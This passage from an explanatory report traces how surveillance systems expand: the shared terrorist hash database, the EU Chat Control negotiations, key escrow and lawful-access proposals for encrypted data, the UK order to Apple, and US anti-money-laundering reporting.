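Terrorism has a less stable legal definition than abuse images, and the companies that share a database of terrorist content have widened its scope several times. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced the database in December 2016 and set up the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism the next year to run their joint work. Members contribute hashes of material they have removed, and each member decides what to do with a match.

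| Date | What the shared list covered | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Material from groups on the United Nations sanctions list, mainly Islamic State, al-Qaeda and their allies | 40,000 hashes |
| July 2019 | The same, plus footage that attackers film themselves, whatever their ideology | 200,000 hashes |
| July 2020 | No change to the criteria | 300,000 hashes |
| July 2021 | The forum announces the addition of attackers' manifestos, branded terrorist publications and certain links | More than 300,000 hashes |

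The 2019 change followed the attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, which the gunman broadcast live on Facebook. He did not belong to any group on the United Nations sanctions list, so the original rule did not cover copies of his video. The 2021 additions responded to another fair criticism, that a list based on those sanctions concentrated on Islamist violence and missed the far right.

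The forum announced each step and had a good reason for it. But the later categories need more judgement than the first. A manifesto may appear in a news report or a university course, and a historian's copy has the same hash as a supporter's. The companies made these decisions themselves, under pressure from governments but without legislation, and outsiders cannot read the entries. NCMEC's auditors could compare the images with a statute, whereas an auditor of the terrorist list would have only the forum's own criteria, which have changed.

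### What deployed scanning gets wrong

Figures from working systems are scarce and measure different things. Apple's figure of three false matches in 100 million images measures how often an innocent photograph raises an alert. An investigator cares more about the share of alerts that are wrong, which can be large when few of the scanned images are known abuse material.

LinkedIn's figures are among the few published results from scanning for known images. In the second half of 2021, its software found 75 apparent matches among European users' files. Staff reviewed them and confirmed 31; the other 44, or 59 per cent, were not abuse material. The total is small, and LinkedIn caught the errors before they could mislead anyone outside the company.

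Irish police received 4,192 referrals from NCMEC in 2020. They confirmed abuse material in 852 (about 20 per cent), found that 471 (11 per cent) were not abuse material, and put the rest in other categories. Germany's federal police received about 205,700 such reports in 2024 and judged that 48 per cent described nothing criminal under German law. These figures show that police can receive many people's private material when no crime has occurred. They don't measure the error rate of hash matching, because the reports also come from users and from software that looks for new images, and the law differs between countries.

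Software that looks for new images has to judge what a picture shows, so it makes a different kind of mistake from hash matching. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his small son's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures. Google's software correctly recognised a naked child and flagged the photographs. Google closed the father's account and reported him, and the police investigated. They cleared him, but Google still refused to restore the account. Hash matching would not have flagged the photographs, because no organisation had listed them.

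European law requires providers that scan messages to report their results, but the reporting has produced little useful data. Breyer's *Chat control evaluation report* quotes the European Commission's 2025 evaluation as finding the available data "insufficient" to judge whether the scanning is proportionate. Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, has campaigned against scanning for years, but the missing data weaken the supporters' case as much as his.

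### The European Union's proposal

On 11 May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation that critics soon called "Chat Control". Its most disputed part was the detection order. If a service still carried a serious risk of abuse despite milder measures, a national authority could ask a court or an independent administrative body to order scanning. Mondaq's *Chat Control* puts the maximum length of an order at 24 months for abuse material and 12 months for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual purposes. The orders could apply to encrypted services, which could have complied only by scanning on the user's device.

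The proposal thus covered three kinds of search. Only the first, for known images, resembles Apple's narrow search, and it requires only a list of those images. Finding new images requires software that estimates what a picture shows, and finding grooming requires software that examines conversations.

The Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, both have to approve the law. In November 2023 the Parliament excluded end-to-end encrypted services from detection orders. The Council was deadlocked until October 2025, when Denmark, then its chair, dropped compulsory scanning and proposed making voluntary scanning permanent. The Council adopted that position on 26 November. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes critics who thought the text would still press companies to scan, by rewarding those that did or penalising those that didn't.

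### The interim rules lapse and return

EU privacy law forbids companies to inspect private messages, so voluntary scanning needed an exemption. The EU granted a temporary one in 2021, with a sunset clause that would end it in August 2024 unless legislators renewed it. They extended it to 3 April 2026 because they had still not agreed on a permanent law.

When the exemption came up for renewal a second time, the Parliament voted on 11 March 2026, by 458 to 103, to extend it only until August 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*. Under that version, companies could have looked for new images or grooming only after someone had made a concrete report. The Council wanted an unchanged extension to 2028, and the talks failed. The European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* records that members then rejected the extension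 by 311 votes to 228, and the exemption expired.

The lapse was a rare case of a sunset clause ending a monitoring power, but it lasted less than four months. Punto Informatico's *Deepfake AI e streaming di abusi sui minori diventano reati* reported that large technology companies intended to keep scanning in breach of the privacy rules. In June the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, reopened the question at a summit. Germany's chancellor and federal police had both criticised the gap in the law, according to Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*.

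The Parliament voted again on 9 July, at a stage where rejecting the Council's text required an absolute majority of 360. Members voted by 314 to 276 to reject it, which was not enough. They did amend it to exclude messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied", in the words of the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026). The words "will be" rule out scanning a message on the phone just before the app encrypts it, which the previous exemption had not expressly prevented.

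All the governments except Hungary accepted the change on 23 July (Council of the EU, 2026). The new exemption, which runs from 31 July 2026 to 3 April 2028, again allows companies to search messages they can read for known images, new images and grooming. According to Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz*, a person must confirm alerts about new images or possible grooming before they go to the authorities, but not necessarily alerts that match known images.

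### The dispute over the permanent law

By June 2026, negotiators for the three institutions had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent regulation too. They still had to decide whose unencrypted messages companies may search. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) describes a choice between allowing services to scan all users' messages voluntarily and requiring them to scan suspects' messages.

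A German diplomatic cable of 18 November set out the positions. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) and Root.cz's *Chat Control* summarise them as follows:

| | What companies could search for | Whose messages |
|---|---|---|
| At least nine governments | Known images, new images and grooming | All users |
| Several other governments | Known and new images | All users |
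| Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands and Slovakia | Known images | All users |
| Poland | Known images | Suspects only |
| European Parliament | Known images | Specific users, with approval in advance |

Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reports that the Parliament wants a judge to give this approval. The Parliament's negotiators would accept compulsory orders on those terms, so they want a search with more legal force and much narrower coverage.

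Child-protection organisations see the narrow coverage as the flaw. The IWF considers matching against known images effective and protective of privacy, and its head of policy, Hannah Swirsky, said in TechRadar's *Chat Control* that limiting detection to individual suspects would be a mistake given the scale of the abuse. A judge can approve a search only for someone already under suspicion, but offenders often first come to notice through a match. A coalition quoted by the children's rights network Eurochild wants a permanent legal basis for detecting every form of abuse, including grooming. According to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, the Council does not want detections to fall below the level that voluntary scanning now achieves.

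More than 600 scientists and security experts from 34 countries supported the Parliament's position in an open letter in early December. They wrote that perceptual hashing is less precise and easier to manipulate than its promoters claim, and that nobody can build a detector of new abuse images or grooming with an error rate below a few per cent. The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* reports their warning that errors at that rate would expose millions of innocent people's messages to review. Dan Sexton, the IWF's technology chief, has called objections of this kind "misconceptions" about how detection works.

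The two sides are partly arguing about different tools. The experience with hash lists supports the IWF on known images, at least where somebody audits the list and staff check the matches. It gives little support for trusting scans for new images or grooming, which no fixed list can define. A law limited to known images would address much of the scientists' complaint about errors, but it would still mean scanning everyone's unencrypted messages without grounds for suspicion, which the Parliament opposes on principle.

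Even the agreement on encryption came into doubt at the start of December. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* reports, citing a leaked document, that Ireland, which was chairing the Council, proposed to drop the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow scanning on people's devices after all. National ambassadors discussed the file on 2 December, and negotiators were due to meet on 8 December. If they do not agree, the interim exemption will continue until April 2028 and will still exclude encrypted messages.

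## Lawful access to encrypted data and key escrow

Scanning searches everyone's files for listed items. Police and intelligence agencies also want to read everything in one suspect's account once they have a warrant. End-to-end encryption prevents this because the provider has no key to hand over. Exceptional access is a built-in way for authorities to read encrypted data. Its supporters claim that a provider can build it to work only with a valid warrant.

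A warrant exposes one person's data, but the provider has to install the access mechanism before anyone knows who the suspects will be. The mechanism therefore has to cover every customer's phone or account, and a flaw in it endangers people who have never been named in a warrant application.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but still allow wiretaps. It relied on key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the encryption key.

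Every chip had a serial number and a permanent key. Officials used secret sharing to split a copy of that key into two parts, and gave one to NIST and the other to an office in the Treasury Department. During a call, the chip encrypted the speech with a temporary key and sent that key, encrypted with the permanent one. Police who had tapped the line could read the serial number from the same data. They had to certify to both agencies that they had legal authority, collect the two parts and combine them to decrypt the call.

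Splitting the key protected users against one corrupt official or one burgled office, but it did not limit access to the terms of the warrant. A permanent key released for one month's calls would also decrypt any earlier calls the police had recorded, and only official procedure stopped them from using it after the warrant expired.

The scheme was voluntary, and hardly anyone outside the government bought the phones. The encryption method was secret, so independent experts could not check it properly. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a device that American officials could unlock, and anyone could use free encryption software instead. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a design flaw that undermined the access mechanism. By 1996 the government had given up on the chip. Computer Weekly's *Privacy will be under unprecedented attack in 2026* (2026) describes it as a failed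 attempt to persuade telephone companies. So few people used Clipper that its history provides little evidence about whether the two agencies would have guarded the keys well.

### The argument of *Keys Under Doormats*

Governments renewed their demands for access to encrypted data after Apple and other companies strengthened their encryption in 2014. Fifteen computer scientists replied in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), and most of them later opposed Apple's photo scanner.

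Modern messaging apps provide forward secrecy by constantly creating new keys and deleting the old ones, so a thief who steals today's key cannot read last year's messages. Exceptional access, however, usually requires someone to keep either the old keys or a master key that can recover them. If an app keeps its messages recoverable for two years, one theft can expose two years of conversations.

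They also warned that an access system would be complex. It has to confirm that a request is genuine, find the right key and release it without letting anyone else get it. Thousands of developers would have to add this to products that work in different ways. Security engineers already struggle to make simple encryption free of errors, and each new feature can interact with the others in ways that nobody has tested.

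The stored keys would also be a concentrated target, because a criminal who stole them could get everyone's data rather than the data on one phone. The scientists pointed to the recent theft of millions of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which showed how much harm one badly protected institution can do.

Their last argument was that if a British company sells a messaging app in China and Britain can demand access, China can demand it too. The company would have to decide which countries' warrants to accept, and a government it refused could ban the app or arrest its local staff.

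None of this proves that safe access is mathematically impossible. Better engineering might reduce the danger from complexity or stolen keys, but it can do much less about a government that issues legally valid warrants against journalists. The scientists asked officials to publish a detailed design that others could test, and over the next few years several academics proposed designs of their own.

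### Access that requires the phone

In *Lawful Device Access without Mass Surveillance Risk* (2018), Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, proposed a way for investigators to open locked phones. The phone stores its passcode in a protected component that can't normally be read. To retrieve it, investigators must connect directly to the hardware and keep the phone for a set period, such as three days. They must also get an authorisation code for that phone from the manufacturer, which checks the warrant first.

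The design guarantees that nobody can use it remotely. A thief who stole all the manufacturer's codes would still have to obtain each phone and wait out the delay. The delay also rules out secretly opening a phone during a short border check, and the owner would probably notice the phone was missing.

These guarantees assume that the protected component resists tampering and that the manufacturer can recognise a genuine warrant. Savage's design does not prevent abuse by other governments, because a police state can seize a dissident's phone and order the manufacturer to cooperate. It also does not help police listen to a live conversation or read an online backup, and suspects could install an app with its own encryption.

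### Access with a price

In *Crypto Crumple Zones* (2018), Charles Wright and Mayank Varia proposed that an app make each key just weak enough for a government to find by trying every possibility, at a very high price. Nobody would need to keep keys in escrow.

Suppose one dollar of computing pays for 2<sup>60</sup> guesses, about a billion billion. If the government has to search 2<sup>80</sup> possible keys, trying them all costs 2<sup>20</sup> dollars, or about $1 million. Each extra binary digit in the key doubles the price, so designers can choose the price. Wright and Varia estimated that they could make each message cost between $1,000 and $1 million to recover. They also added a much larger puzzle that a government would have to spend $100 million to several billion dollars solving before it could recover any messages.

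If opening each key costs $1 million, an agency with $100 million a year can open only 100 keys a year, even if it has already paid for the larger puzzle. It would have to choose its targets carefully and could not search a whole population. But the limit depends on the agency's budget and the price of computing. If that price halves every two years, opening a key will cost $31,250 in ten years.

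| Annual budget | Keys opened at $1 million each | Keys opened at $31,250 each |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 2 | 64 |
| $100 million | 100 | 3,200 |
| $5 billion | 5,000 | 160,000 |

The design therefore favours rich states. A small country investigating a murder might never have the money to solve the first puzzle, while a large intelligence agency could read thousands of messages. Developers could make new keys longer as computing became cheaper, but that would not protect messages that someone had already copied and stored.

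The design also limits access by price instead of by warrant, so anyone who can pay can open a message without a judge's approval, and some secrets are worth far more than $1 million. The design does guarantee that mass reading stays expensive, provided that nobody finds a faster way to solve the puzzles.

### Access that leaves public evidence

Matthew Green, Gabriel Kaptchuk and Gijs Van Laer concentrated on secret misuse in *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (2021). In their main design, police can activate a warrant only by adding an entry to a public record that nobody can alter undetected. The entry need not name the suspect and could, for example, reveal only how many people the warrant covers. The system can also enforce limits, such as a maximum number of warrants.

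Every message carries an extra encrypted field. If an active warrant covers the sender, police can recover the message from this field. Otherwise, they can recover nothing from it. The field looks the same in both cases, so suspects do not learn that they are under surveillance. Each message also carries a proof that the sender constructed the field correctly, and the provider refuses to deliver messages without one.

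The protocol guarantees that neither police nor a thief with stolen police keys can read messages without leaving public evidence. This assumes that the record stays intact, that people use apps that follow the protocol, and that somebody with the power to object is watching. The public could see warrants rise from 200 a year to 20,000, but could not tell whether a particular entry concerned a murderer or an opposition politician.

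This version works only for messages sent after police activate a warrant, but investigators usually want to know what a suspect wrote before the crime. The paper also describes a version that can reach earlier messages, but it depends on a form of cryptography that nobody yet knows how to make practical.

Of the three designs, this one comes closest to allowing access only with a valid warrant, because it ties each use to an official authorisation. It cannot verify that the authorisation was justified, and none of the three has a record of use by police.

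### Two phone networks with built-in access

Telephone companies have used built-in access for decades, and many countries legally require them to provide equipment for wiretaps. Their systems differ from these designs because carriers can already hear most ordinary calls.

Intruders used that equipment against the Greek government. They installed hidden software in Vodafone Greece's exchanges and, from 2004 to March 2005, tapped about 100 mobile phones, including those of the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, and several ministers. The Greek authority for communications privacy found that the software had activated interception functions built into the exchanges. These functions copied the calls to prepaid phones that the intruders controlled.

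Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis explained in *The Athens Affair* (2007) why nobody noticed the intruders' wiretaps. Ericsson had supplied Vodafone's exchanges with interception functions, but Vodafone had not bought the management system that would have recorded their use, so the intruders' software could start taps without leaving a record in the logs. Vodafone discovered the software only after text messages began to fail, and removed it before investigators could trace who was listening.

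A larger case emerged in the United States in 2024, when officials began disclosing that hackers linked to the Chinese government, known as Salt Typhoon, had entered the networks of several US carriers. In a joint statement that November, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied information subject to US law enforcement requests under court orders. A foreign spy service could use such information to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching.

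The case shows that data collected for lawful access can be valuable to an intruder, though the two agencies did not say that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems, so it is not evidence that lawful access caused the breach. A month later, CISA advised senior officials and other likely targets to use end-to-end encrypted messaging.

Both cases support the warning about concentrated targets. The Greek case is stronger evidence because the intruders used the built-in function itself. Neither case tests a modern design with split keys or a public record of use. A public record might have exposed the Greek taps within days.

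### What police say they lose, and what else they can do

Europol, the EU's police agency, wrote in its 2026 report on online crime that criminals' use of end-to-end encryption creates major blind spots. Security.NL's *Europol* quotes the agency complaining that these obstacles make it harder to identify suspects, confirm evidence and stop immediate threats. The British government gives terrorism and child sexual abuse as its main reasons for wanting access, according to Singh's *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access*.

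Figures on how often encryption blocks investigators are hard to find. European officials often say that 85 per cent of criminal investigations now rely on electronic evidence, a figure repeated in Agence Europe's *Lawful access to data by law enforcement authorities*, but this doesn't measure how often encryption prevents investigators from reading that evidence. The FBI said that it had failed to open nearly 7,800 phones and other devices in its 2017 financial year, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted some of them more than once. The Washington Post reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

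Even 1,000 locked phones could include evidence of terrible crimes, so the smaller number does not refute the argument for access. But it makes it harder to judge whether the benefit justifies weakening everyone's protection. A useful count would also include how many cases police solved by other means.

Police can ask carriers for call records and locations, read online backups that are not end-to-end encrypted, and use commercial tools to unlock phones they have seized. They can also hack, as the French police did when they broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network used mainly by criminals. That operation led to more than 6,600 arrests, according to the Walsroder Zeitung's *EU-Kommission will Europol-Büros in allen EU-Staaten und KI-Offensive* (2026).

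Hacking avoids putting a permanent weakness in every phone, but it is not always narrowly targeted. The French operation collected messages from tens of thousands of users at once, before investigators knew what each had done. Hacking also gives governments a reason to leave flaws in ordinary products unrepaired. Its main safeguard is that it takes time and money, so police usually have to choose whom to hack.

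### The British order to Apple

Britain has the best-documented recent attempt to compel access. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to carry out warrants. This can include the ability to remove encryption that the company has applied. Police or intelligence agencies still need a separate warrant to read any data.

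Computer Weekly's *Apple’s appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal over the UK’s encryption ‘backdoor’* describes the checks on a notice to a company. The home secretary must consult the company and consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and an independent judicial commissioner must approve the decision. The company can request a review, which involves a board of technical experts from industry and the agencies. Its last resort is the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. The company may not reveal that the notice exists without the home secretary's permission.

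The dispute concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that Apple introduced in 2022 to extend end-to-end encryption to iCloud. Under the standard setting, Apple keeps keys to users' backups, photographs and notes, and can unlock this data in response to a warrant.

In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain had ordered Apple to make protected data accessible worldwide. Apple stopped offering the advanced setting to new British users that month and challenged the order. A tribunal document from August 2025, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data*, described obligations that applied "globally" and to all iCloud users. The tribunal only assumed these details were true, so that it could hear legal arguments in public without confirming that the order existed.

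The worldwide demand angered the American government. On 19 August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. The Financial Times reported six weeks later that Britain had issued a new order in September. IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order* describes the new order as limited to British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

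The government refused throughout to confirm or deny that any notice existed. On 19 November 2026, the tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), rejected the government's argument that confirming one would damage national security. They stated that the home secretary "has given Apple a technical capability notice", as quoted in The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*. According to Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, no British court had ever publicly confirmed such a notice against the government's wishes.

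The ruling did not cancel the notice. The tribunal still has to decide how much of the notice the public may see, and the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple's encryption backdoor order* reports that the advanced setting remains unavailable in Britain.

The British system limits disclosure fairly well on paper. Computer Weekly notes that the notice supports warrants against named people and premises, or against several targets in one investigation, but not bulk interception. The system's secrecy makes the checks much harder to assess. Judges review notices, but part of the September hearing was closed to Apple and the campaign groups, and a lawyer appointed by the tribunal argued on their behalf. Apple also needed British permission to brief American officials. Carmichael and colleagues quote a letter from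 two members of Congress, who wrote that Britain had let Apple brief the vice-president and the attorney general but not Congress.

Britain also did not get a mechanism that opens only for a valid warrant. Apple says it has never built a "backdoor" or master key and never will. Instead, new British users have to rely on keys that Apple holds, the arrangement *Keys Under Doormats* warned about. Supporters of access can fairly reply that this is Apple's default worldwide and that the company considers it safe enough for most customers, but British users have lost the option of stronger protection.

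### The EU's plans

The European Union has so far avoided a direct order of this kind. An expert group set up in 2023 made 42 recommendations on police access to data, according to a communication published by the Council of the EU. In June 2025 the European Commission responded with a plan that included a "technology roadmap" on encryption, intended to find ways for police to read encrypted data lawfully while protecting security and fundamental rights.

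Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes its plan to enable more effective law enforcement access* found no indication that the Commission would propose a law to break encryption, and gave the second quarter of 2026 as the target for the roadmap. According to Wahl (2025), the Commission also promised research to give Europol new decryption tools from 2030. Such tools could help police open a seized phone without every manufacturer having to build in access.

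In March 2026 the Dutch justice minister, David van Weel, told parliament that the Commission's references to decryption concerned seized phones and its strategy did not call for breaking encryption. He added that access should remain limited to specific communications, case by case. Security.NL's *Minister* also reports his government's view that companies should not have to weaken encryption for all their users. Those conditions would rule out most forms of key escrow.

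Austria's computer emergency team, CERT.at (2025), doubted that the European Commission could meet all its aims at once. It described the officials as hoping for a "magic bullet" and noted that they had offered no concrete solution. In an open letter, 39 organisations and 43 experts asked to take part in the work (EDRi, *Technical experts call on Commissioner Virkkunen for a seat on the table*, 2025). The Commission said its new expert group would include specialists in encryption and fundamental rights as well as police.

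In June 2026 the Commission also proposed doubling Europol's staff and widening its powers over data, which rights groups called surveillance creep (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU moves to turn Europol into an operational police force*).

Europe may also face demands from its allies. By September 2026 Canada's Senate was studying Bill C-22, which would require companies to build in capabilities for lawful access. TechRadar's *Digital rights advocates urge EU to step in and save encryption* reports that a coalition of privacy groups argued the bill would let a Canadian minister secretly order a European company to weaken products used across the EU. If the coalition is right about the bill, a European company could receive conflicting but legally valid orders from two democracies.

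## Bank reports on money laundering

American banks and other businesses send the government more than 25 million reports a year about their customers' money. The government doesn't need a warrant to get these reports, though police generally need one to read a suspect's messages. The reports are supposed to expose money laundering, or disguising the proceeds of crime as legitimate income. The reporting began with a rule about large cash payments and grew into general monitoring of the financial system.

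### From large payments to suspicious ones

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 after hearing how secret foreign accounts helped tax evaders, insider traders and organised criminals. Despite its name, the Act reduced secrecy by requiring banks to keep records that investigators could obtain later and to report large cash transactions as they happened. Law professor Judge and economist Kashyap explain in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) that Congress left the details to the Treasury, which could therefore widen the rules without a new law.

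In 1972 the Treasury set the threshold for these cash reports at $10,000 in a day. Each report gives the customer's name, address and taxpayer number, whether or not anything looks wrong.

Banks and civil liberties groups challenged the Act, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1974. Two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, the Court ruled that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, did not protect bank records that had helped convict a man of running an illegal whiskey still. The Court reasoned that the records belonged to the bank and that he had voluntarily given it the information. Congress responded with a privacy law in 1978, but exempted the reports that banks must file.

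Customers could avoid a cash report by splitting a large deposit into smaller ones. In 1986 Congress made both this practice, called structuring, and money laundering itself federal crimes. In 1992 it authorised the Treasury to require banks to report any transaction they found suspicious, and a standard form followed in 1996.

A suspicious activity report requires much more judgement than a cash report. No fixed list of warning signs defines suspicion, so each bank relies on its software and staff to decide which transactions to report, generally those of $5,000 or more. Staff explain in writing what worried them and must not tell the customer about the report.

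After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act made fighting terrorist financing one of the system's aims and required more businesses to monitor their customers. Judge and Kashyap note that requirements to check customers' identities and activities, which banks had long resisted, passed without meaningful opposition.

Other countries adopted the same model through the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body founded in 1989 to fight drug money. It publishes standards, evaluates countries against them and lists those that fall short, which can make foreign banks reluctant to do business there. Global Anticorruption Blog's *The Forgotten History of Anti-Money Laundering Law* (2025) calls the FATF's early preference for suspicious activity reports a historical accident. The FATF could have emphasised reports on international transfers or on particular places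 instead.

### Four routes of growth

The first route required no decision, because the Treasury never raised the $10,000 threshold. The US consumer price index averaged 38.8 in 1970 and about 322 in 2025, so $10,000 in 1970 had the buying power of about $83,000 in 2025. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, uses 1972 as its starting year and gives an equivalent of $72,880 in 2023. Adjusting the threshold for inflation would have eliminated at least 90 per cent of cash reports in every year from 2014 to 2023.

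The second route was to cover more kinds of business. Close monitoring of banks encouraged criminals to move their money elsewhere, so Congress and the Treasury extended the rules to casinos, money transmitters, securities brokers and others. About 335,000 businesses and other filers now send reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that runs the database, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

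The list of crimes also grew. Monitoring first focused on tax evasion and organised crime, then expanded to include drugs in the 1980s and terrorism in 2001. In fiscal 2025 FinCEN alerted banks to signs of Iranian oil smuggling, fraud using deepfakes, and sexual extortion. These alerts in effect add to the list of things banks flag, and they can be political. In January 2024 Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, said that after the 2021 attack on the Capitol, FinCEN had circulated material suggesting that banks search payment messages for words such as "Trump" and "MAGA".

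Many more agencies also gained access to the reports. In the year to April 1991, federal agencies consulted just over 15,000 cash reports, according to GAO's *Money Laundering* (1991). In fiscal 2023, law enforcement agencies opened about 4 million. FinCEN now gives 464 federal, state and local agencies direct access. In the European Union, a directive gave police access to central registers of bank accounts, according to a document from the Council of the EU.

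FinCEN received 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025. The number of suspicious activity reports has grown much faster over the long run. Filings by banks and credit unions rose 27-fold, from about 81,000 in 1997, the first full year of the new form, to 2.19 million in 2025, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). These figures exclude the other businesses that began filing later.

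Judge and Kashyap describe this history as "a largely one-way ratchet". The Treasury did introduce some exemptions from cash reporting in the 1990s, but large banks told GAO that they seldom used them because documenting an exemption costs more than filing a report.

### How many reports anyone reads

By the end of 2023, agencies had used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4 per cent of the 167 million cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. GAO also counted the reports that most of the main agencies opened on their own systems. In 2023, agencies opened less than 3 per cent of the 167 million reports through the portal and these systems combined.

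These figures can overstate or understate how many reports investigators read. An investigator can download 5,000 reports at once and read none of them, or read the essential details on a search screen without opening a report. Reports filed in 2023 had little time to become useful, but even after nine years, agencies had used the portal to open only 7.6 per cent of the reports filed in 2014.

Officials at the Department of Homeland Security told GAO that most cash reports describe lawful activity. Grocery and convenience shops, restaurants and petrol stations appear most often. Many reports also include details that investigators rarely want. For example, businesses state the customer's gender in 77 per cent of cash reports, but about 60 per cent of agencies seldom or never use it.

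Agencies search the database much more often than they open reports. FinCEN counted 63.9 million searches in fiscal 2025, 96 per cent of them by federal agencies that hold copies of the data or connect their own systems to it. GAO found that FinCEN does not track how agencies use the copies they download. Each agency must keep its own access log, so the agency that searches the data also holds most of the evidence of whether the search was proper.

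Purpose limitation, the legal rule that ties data to the use that justified collecting it, adds little protection here because the Bank Secrecy Act's stated purposes already include criminal, tax and regulatory investigations. Access controls did not stop a Treasury employee from giving BuzzFeed News thousands of suspicious activity reports, which journalists around the world used for the "FinCEN Files" in 2020. The reports showed that large banks had often reported customers and then continued to move those customers' money.

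### Whether more reports catch more criminals

Europol's *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) found that only about 10 per cent of suspicious transaction reports in the European Union led to further investigation, a share that had not changed since 2006. Countries define these reports differently, so the average combines different kinds of report. The Netherlands, for example, uses a lower standard, asking businesses to report "unusual" transactions, and its financial intelligence unit decides which are suspicious enough for the police to see. The unit received almost 3.5 million reports in 2024, up from 2.3 million the year before, according to AML Intelligence's *Number of STRs in Netherlands surges in 2024* (2025). The Dutch system limits what the police see much better than the American one, which gives them direct access.

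Pol (2020) gives a harsher and much-quoted estimate in *Anti-money laundering*, where he calls the policy possibly the least effective in the world. In a passage quoted by Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), he calculates that authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, or 0.1 per cent. He puts the cost to businesses at more than $300 billion.

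Nobody can measure criminal income directly, and Pol warned that the data were poorly validated. His percentage also counts only recovered money, so it omits prosecutions and any crime that the rules deter. Some criminal income doesn't need laundering, since a dealer can spend cash on rent and food. Mondaq's *Europol's first financial and economic crime threat assessment* gives a later Europol estimate that European authorities recover less than 2 per cent of criminal proceeds. That could be up to 20 times Pol's figure, but it is still very low. Even if Pol's figure were too low by a factor of 50, the true rate would be only 5 per cent.

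*Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* (Jensen, Hansen and Rose, 2025) compared the number of reports filed in each EU country from 2006 to 2014 with the country's average number of money-laundering convictions over the next three years, both adjusted for population.

At first they found a power law with an exponent below one, so convictions rise more slowly than reports. If the exponent were 0.5, a country would need four times as many reports to get twice as many convictions. The relationship held when they allowed for the sizes of police forces and shadow economies. But reports and convictions both generally rose over the period, and once they accounted for that trend and for lasting differences between countries, the link was no longer statistically significant.

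This is better evidence than a recovery rate because it measures the effect of additional reports. However, it leaves out convictions for the underlying fraud or drug dealing, which a report might have helped to secure. It also concerns the number of reports, so it does not show that a country could abolish them without harm.

### Why banks report too much

A regulator can fine a bank for missing a suspicious transaction, but a needless report brings no comparable penalty, so compliance staff have a strong reason to file when in doubt. Jensen and colleagues heard bank employees call these filings "defensive reports".

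Suppose a report costs $100 to prepare, and a bank that fails to report a real crime pays $1 million in penalties.

| Chance that the transaction is criminal | Expected penalty for not reporting | Cost of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $10,000 | $100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 | $100 |

The bank saves money by reporting any transaction with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being criminal. Near that threshold, 9,999 of every 10,000 reports would be false positives. Raising the penalty to $10 million would lower the threshold to 1 in 100,000 and make the reports even less informative.

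The economist Előd Takáts formalized this argument in 2011 and called the result "crying wolf". In his model, heavier fines can leave the authorities knowing less, because useful reports are harder to find among worthless ones. He proposed lower fines and a fee for each report, to discourage banks from filing weak ones. Jensen and colleagues note that American experience fits the model, since reports increased but convictions did not.

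Banks have reason to worry about penalties. GAO found that federal regulators cited about 23 per cent of the banks they supervised for violations of the Bank Secrecy Act each year from fiscal 2015 to 2018, although few were serious violations. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025, nearly all of it on TD Bank, which had failed for years to monitor most of its transactions. That case also shows why regulators are reluctant to stop punishing banks that report too little.

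### Customers who lose their accounts

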